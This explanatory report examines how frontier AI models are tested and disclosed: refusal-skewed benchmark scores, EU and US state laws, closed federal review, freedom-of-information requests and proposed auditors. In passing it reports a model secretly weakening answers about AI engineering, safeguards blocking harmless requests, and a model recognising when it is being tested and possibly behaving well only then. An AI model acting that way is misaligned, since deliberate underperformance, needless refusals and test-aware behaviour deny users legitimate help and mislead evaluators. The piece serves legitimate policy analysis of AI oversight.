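Both science scores are misleading. If they come from the same run, Opus 4.8 gave about 40% of the correct answers behind the 93.18%. Fable must also have refused at least 37.6% of the questions, so it answered no more than 62.4% and got at least 89% of those right. A reader who took 55.56% as a measure of Fable's scientific knowledge would be treating refusals as lack of knowledge, a mistake that a safety test has to avoid.

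The figures from Agents' Last Exam are not quite consistent. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, 17.6% of those in which Opus took part, and 22.0% overall. These rates imply that Opus took part in only about 15% of tasks, so the reported 35% must count something else. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Fable on both the full test and the tasks Fable did alone.

The combined score is more useful to a biologist deciding whether to pay for Fable, because Opus would also answer many of their questions. A government needs a test without the safeguards to learn how much Fable could help an attacker who got past them, but none of these organisations could run one.

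Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company accepted the safeguards' drawbacks for legitimate users because misuse in a field like biology "could potentially be catastrophic". That is a serious reason, and exempting self-declared testers would invite criminals to pose as testers. Anthropic also acknowledges on a help page that the safeguards still block harmless requests. It has kept adjusting them and later switched the model that handles blocked biology requests from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5, so a score from June may no longer describe what customers get.

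The safeguard for AI engineering was at first hidden from users. Anthropic's system card disclosed that the model would recognise requests about developing leading language models and make its answers less effective. Anthropic dropped the secrecy after an outcry and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", Willison reported. Testers can count visible refusals, but if a developer secretly weakens some answers, testers will record a lower score and have no reason to doubt it.

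The no-retention rule in ARC Prize's testing policy conflicted with Anthropic's requirement that all Fable users let it keep their requests and the answers for 30 days. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could run the test without handing over its questions. It tested a later Anthropic model in July, but ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the short testing window left time for only one effort setting on ARC-AGI-3.

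On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under export-control law. Within 90 minutes the company suspended both models worldwide, so the testers lost all access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Protect Democracy's complaint.

### What the European and state laws require

Three laws cover much of what developers of the most capable models must disclose, but none requires them to publish their full test results.

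| | Who tests | What the public sees | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | the developer, and usually outside evaluators if it has signed the code | a summary of the safety report, where needed to assess or reduce risks | the full report, which goes to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | the developer | a safety framework, and a report on each new model | redacted passages, incident reports and assessments of internal use |
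| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | the developer | its safety protocols | sensitive details |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model with up-to-date methods, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks found and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so.

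The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models as well. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. They also promise to give some outside evaluators free access after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. This access would have helped with Fable, at least for the evaluators Anthropic accepted.

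Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require companies to use any.

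SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This ban resembles the FTC's substantiation rule but is weaker, because it exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. The university centre that tested Evolv's scanner had no such duty when it left the knife scores out of its public report.

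New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. The act also creates an office to oversee developers. Congress could override both states' laws. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft that would temporarily block certain state AI laws.

### Federal review behind closed doors

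The US government has taken the opposite approach, with more testing by officials and less publication. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

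The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, not the biological risks behind many of Fable's refusals. The order also rules out using its provisions to create compulsory licensing, but "voluntary" is a poor description of what happened that June. Besides the directive to Anthropic, officials asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

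Officials told CAISI that month to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). The Standing also reports that CAISI had published more than 40, but the Commerce Department said only that CAISI had completed that many. Some of those evaluations covered unreleased models, so the public probably never saw all of them.

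The White House finished its AI framework by August and kept it private. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). People briefed on the final version told Axios that it covers only closed models and doesn't clearly define what counts as state of the art or as a national security risk. Developers would have to store models in high-security environments and log who uses them during the review (Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026)). Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the framework has no process for reporting incidents to the public before a model's release, and that even the companies involved were working largely from memory.

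It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to fail them, but secrecy about the rules is harder to justify. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

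### Freedom of information requests

CAISI and the four agencies that Protect Democracy sued are all subject to the US Freedom of Information Act. On 7 August 2026, in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), Protect Democracy asked for the text of the framework within 20 business days, and for information on who took part, on what terms and under what legal authority. It sued on 1 September and narrowed its request two weeks later.

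On 30 October, 12 weeks after the request, the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of what it had found:

- the seven-page framework, dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, which the government says covers the legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the partners cleared for early access to a model.

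The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had refused to release documents about the framework despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The government cited exemptions for national security, information protected by a cybersecurity law, confidential business information, and internal or legal advice, and said it could not release even parts of the documents.

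The national security exemption looks odd here because it applies only to properly classified information, and in August a White House official had defended keeping the framework private by saying "just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". Officials may have classified the framework later, which the law sometimes allows. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November.

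Even if Protect Democracy got everything it asked for, it would learn the rules of the tests but not the scores, because it did not request classified benchmarks. A request to CAISI for a particular model's results would be harder to win, because the developer could argue that the results are confidential business information, and CAISI may have run the test in a classified setting.

Delay is also a problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of federal FOIA requests reached a record high in the 2025 financial year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple one. At that pace, someone who requested a document about Fable 5's suspension when it happened in June would have received it at the end of November, after Anthropic had released several newer models.

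Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers it. The department can refuse a request on grounds of national security or commercial harm, but in either case it must weigh the public interest in disclosure. A requester can therefore argue that the public interest favours release. The American exemptions for classified and confidential business information contain no such balancing test.

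The EU's rules on access to documents apply to the AI Office, but they protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. California's SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports and their assessments of internal use from the state's public-records law. METR and Apollo are private organisations, so these laws generally do not apply to them.

### What would transfer from face recognition

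NIST's face recognition programme runs a standing test on hidden data, has developers sign an agreement to publish beforehand, and reports results under the developers' names. Testers of language models could copy all three practices, and ARC Prize comes closest to doing so. It says it has used a hidden test set from the beginning, and it publishes named results under rules that sponsors can't change.

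Keeping the test data hidden is the hardest part of NIST's method to copy for closed language models. NIST's photographs never leave its computers, but companies keep closed models on their own servers, so testers have to send every question there. A promise to delete the questions protects them less than a disconnected computer does, and Anthropic would not make that promise for Fable.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called PeerBench that works more like a supervised exam. Testers run each model in a sealed environment. Before they publish anything, they commit to a digital fingerprint of the questions and answers, so they can't secretly change them. After each round, they retire a fixed share of the questions and can release them for others to inspect.

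If testers retired a random fifth of the questions each round, about a third of the original set would still be in use after five rounds. Retiring the oldest questions first would replace the whole set in that time. Either way, someone has to keep writing good replacements. Keeping questions secret also makes their errors harder to find, as the errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems showed, and PeerBench's delayed release is a sensible way to address this.

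Testing in a sealed environment would require a company to hand over a copy of its most valuable product. Developers have good reason to fear theft, but such a handover isn't impossible. If the reports about the American framework are correct, participating companies may already have to place their models in high-security environments for the government. A public testing body with similar security could run hidden questions on the models and publish the scores.

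Cost is a smaller obstacle for governments and rich companies than for non-profit testers. ARC Prize's 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark cost about $357,000 in total. NIST charges face recognition developers nothing for testing because taxpayers fund it.

Hidden questions don't help if the model can tell it is being tested. METR found that GPT-5 sometimes worked out in its reasoning that it was being tested, and specifically by METR. This matters more for tests of honesty than for mathematics problems, because a model might behave well only because it suspects a test. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or they can study records of ordinary use, as METR and Redwood did with the Hugging Face transcripts from OpenAI's internal testing. Studying records requires even more access to the developer's files.

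Fixing the publication date in advance would be much easier. It needs only a contract, signed before anyone knows the results, that says what the tester will publish and when. METR needed OpenAI's approval, CAISI had to stop publishing, and British ministers knew of the bias in police face searches for more than a year before the public did. If a contract had set the date, each delay would at least have been a visible breach.

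Such a contract has to account for findings that are dangerous to publish in full. A tester shouldn't publish the prompts that made a model explain how to grow a pathogen, but can still publish how many tasks the model completed, how many attempts it had and whether the safeguards were on. Similarly, Evolv's overall miss rate could have been published without a list of the knives it missed.

Naming companies in test results should be less of a problem than it is in identity checking, where Homeland Security used codes in place of names to attract nervous vendors. So few companies make leading models that readers could often guess which company a code stood for. Testers also need to verify that the model they received is the one on sale. Officials have encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible, according to Axios, but a model can still change a lot in the last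 few months before release, as OpenAI's o3 did.

### Auditors for AI companies

Brundage and colleagues propose going beyond tests of single models by having auditors check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, with access to its staff, training records and the inside of its models. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. At the second, which it recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

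The proposal addresses the main weakness in METR's report on GPT-5, which relied partly on OpenAI's assurances. It would also catch a developer that tested a dangerous ability badly, since auditors would choose their own methods. But a company would still normally pay its auditor, as vendors pay iBeta for certificates, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, limiting moves between jobs at auditors and developers, creating a body to audit the auditors, and researching other ways to pay for audits. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that already test AI models, including METR and Apollo, and could gain from the demand for audits.

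Developers object mainly that the rules could expose secrets and overlap with one another. In August 2025 OpenAI urged California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU code or had a testing agreement with CAISI. The complaint about overlap is fair, since testing three times for the same risk would waste time, but it doesn't justify accepting a confidential federal test in place of a public report. On secrecy, Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive files to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. They propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a summary.

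That compromise carries a familiar risk, because a summary can be accurate and still leave out the worst result. To prevent this, auditors would have to write the summary themselves, or at least have the right to say publicly that it is misleading.

In Washington, the debate is mostly about who should do the testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the executive order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. It recommends government-funded research centres as outside assessors, because they have secure buildings and don't depend on AI companies for money. A Senate bill, S.5061, would instead make the NSA's review compulsory and add penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Using the research centres would make the tests more independent, and the bill would stop developers from refusing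 them, but neither change would by itself make the scores public.

### Verdicts on safety claims

The public can't test claims about how much Fable 5 or Mythos 5 could help an attacker in biology or cybersecurity. The testers who published results either had their requests refused by the model or never had access to it. Government institutes may have tested versions with fewer safeguards, but nobody else can use confidential results to confirm a claim.

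METR's conclusion supports OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5, but other researchers still cannot test that assessment either, because they lack the information OpenAI gave METR. Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 does not overturn Anthropic's safety claims, which were about a later version. A firmer verdict would have required an outside evaluator to repeat the same tests on the released model and publish the result without asking Anthropic first.
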